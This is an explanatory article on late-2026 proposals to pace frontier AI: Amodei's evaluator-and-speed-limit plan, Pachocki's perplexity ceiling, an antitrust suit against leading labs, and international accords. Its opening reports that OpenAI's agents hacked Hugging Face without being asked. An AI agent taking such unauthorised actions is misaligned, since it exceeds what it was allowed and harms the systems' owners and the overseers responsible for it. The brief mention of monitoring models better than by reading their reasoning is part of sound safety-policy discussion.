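*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed limiting how fast companies improve their models' capabilities. Amodei's reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk, and that a coordinated slowdown would allow that time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

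Amodei's plan starts with evaluators from outside groups working inside each developer with access similar to an employee's, as supervisors already do at banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law hinders such agreements. The September essay gave no figure for the maximum pace. Governments would also try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators whether or not its rivals did, and Amodei asked governments to require the same of other companies.

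In the payoff table, evaluators raise the chance that a company gets caught. They can also see internal-only use. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, have had this access at Anthropic since mid-October.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law to enforce the plan. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details. For 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a much more capable new model to advance the next generation, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also block training, release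 or internal use of a model that crossed a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety. Amodei prefers such thresholds to limits on compute, but would let the agency set them.

Anthropic has imposed a shorter version on itself, waiting 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on future ones, again with an exception for safety. The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 gives some idea of how much longer a company would agree to wait if its rivals had to wait too, although Anthropic may also have wanted to start with a small experiment.

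The company has also postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and Freedom Bunker reports that it has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Before it went public, Anthropic repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, according to the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. The two clearly conflict when a company accepts a delay that its competitors don't share.

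Those competitors have been slow to follow. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported Amodei's September proposal on the day it appeared, but Google released four Gemini 4 models between October and 18 November. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, also agreed, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. Withholding them would leave staff free to use the models to build stronger ones. Anthropic itself launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 two months after Amodei's first essay.

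### Pachocki's ceiling

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit that would be easier to express as a number. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by how well they predict text. After the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model can assign a probability to every token that might come next. For a text of N tokens that the model did not see in training, its score is

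log-perplexity = −(1 ÷ N) × Σ ln p(i)

where p(i) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower score is better. At 0.99 a model typically gives the right token a probability of about 37%, and at 0.69 about 50%.

OpenAI published its own scores, which Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* summarises. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began to solve long-standing problems in mathematics after OpenAI upgraded it. Pachocki expects further major capabilities to appear at scores between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

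Pachocki wants developers to commit to a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can monitor models better. The milestone could be a monitoring method more reliable than reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no first limit or date. He also did not say who would verify that a developer had reached the milestone, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). As proposed, the limit would depend on each company complying voluntarily.

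Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its score per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,100. If the first scores 0.76, the second scores 0.69 and appears to have reached Pachocki's danger zone. Scoring per character instead of per token would fix this, and OpenAI staff replied that an adjustment would not be difficult.

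The larger problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Models improve a great deal when developers later train them to reason step by step, but Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki acknowledging that this does not lower the score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would therefore have missed most of the progress OpenAI made between them. Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, adds that a developer could easily make its score worse without losing much of the ability it cares about.

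Perplexity still has an advantage over compute as the basis for a limit, because it also falls when a developer finds a more efficient way to train. Mowshowitz thinks perplexity would be useful even if each company's models could only be compared with its own earlier ones. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing numbers that competitors can use to judge its progress.

### The antitrust suit

Companies that agree to slow down may be breaking the law. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, and that subscribers get less for their money as a result. Their main evidence is that Sam Altman, Musk and Hassabis all publicly supported Amodei's essay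 on the day he published it.

The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to the complaint quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself or asking Congress for regulation. There is a precedent from 1978, when the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the ground that cheap work would be unsafe. The AI companies can respond that public statements of support are not an agreement, especially since several of them kept releasing models.

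The court has not settled that question. In November a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

Amodei had foreseen the problem, and in his essay he asked the government to mediate between developers or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but could start work without an exemption or a law. They may have been thinking of different kinds of cooperation. Developers can share testing methods, report incidents and admit evaluators without restricting what they sell. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the White House accord signed by six companies on 29 September already commits them to meet regularly to develop common standards. An agreement to postpone releases, or to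 stop training at a score of 0.70, would carry much more legal risk because it restricts the product. Altman's position is reasonable for cooperation that leaves products unrestricted, but Pachocki's proposal would restrict them.

An antitrust exemption looks unlikely. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would grant one to such powerful companies. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about an exemption, and most who answered opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could say in guidance which conversations between companies they consider safe, and revise it quickly if companies abused it. But the guidance would not bind a court or stop customers from suing.

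A law requiring the delay would avoid most of this difficulty, because companies would not need an agreement with their rivals. However, President Trump rejected the calls for regulation in September.

### Developers in other countries

An American law would apply to Google and SpaceXAI but have little power over the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai. Amodei wants the US to seek safety cooperation with China while restricting its access to advanced chips and limiting distillation. He welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

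Chip controls would reduce the business that company C could take from A and B, making it easier for A and B to accept a common rule. But they also give C's government less reason to join. China Daily, a state newspaper, compared the proposed arrangement to a club that had written its rules before announcing the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. China would have a stronger reason to accept limits if its developers got something in return, such as better access to chips, but that would shrink the American lead that Amodei wants to protect.

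The broadest international attempt so far is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The alerts could help a developer fix a fault before its model causes the same accident. But the Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, so no company gives up sales by signing, and releasing a model early breaks no specific promise.

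Neither the US nor China signed, nor did Google or Meta. Google and Meta had both signed the White House accord, while Microsoft's chief executive attended that event without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both documents. Neither document legally binds the companies or covers any of the leading Chinese developers.

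### Whether common limits protect the leaders

Critics suspect that the largest companies want limits because limits would keep competitors out. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the company that is winning set the pace. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that when rules apply only to companies with large legal teams, those companies end up writing the rules. According to *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026), 26 state attorneys general have asked Congress to legislate on AI safety without protecting the leading companies from competition.

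The financial accounts of closed developers give this suspicion some support. If every developer delayed its next model by six weeks, each could sell its current one for six weeks longer. At Anthropic's margins in early 2026, that would bring in about $2.5 billion, less the rent on any idle training machines. Subscribers would pay the same price for an older model, the injury the plaintiffs in the antitrust case describe.

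A limit's effect on competition depends on its form. An equal delay keeps the leader as far ahead as before. A ceiling on capability makes the leader stop first and gives others time to catch up, which should push prices down. Amodei's capability thresholds and Pachocki's perplexity limit are both ceilings, so a company that cared only about its lead would have little reason to propose them. But a ceiling that lifts when a developer proves its model safe would favour companies with many safety researchers, and Anthropic is moving dozens of technical staff into safety and security and plans to add more than 100.

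As safeguards, Amodei has proposed that the law cover only frontier companies, that a qualified agency set the thresholds, and that outside evaluators check compliance. He adds, in passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that even companies that follow the rules should be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. These last two provisions would cost Anthropic money, so a company that only wanted protection would probably have left them out.

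Exempting small companies spares them the cost of compliance, but a start-up that grew large enough to compete at the frontier would have to meet thresholds designed around its established rivals, unless the agency had also consulted smaller developers. Le Pogam also complains that Amodei offers no check on the officials who could block a model. The Center for American Progress recommends public disclosure and court review, which would provide such a check.
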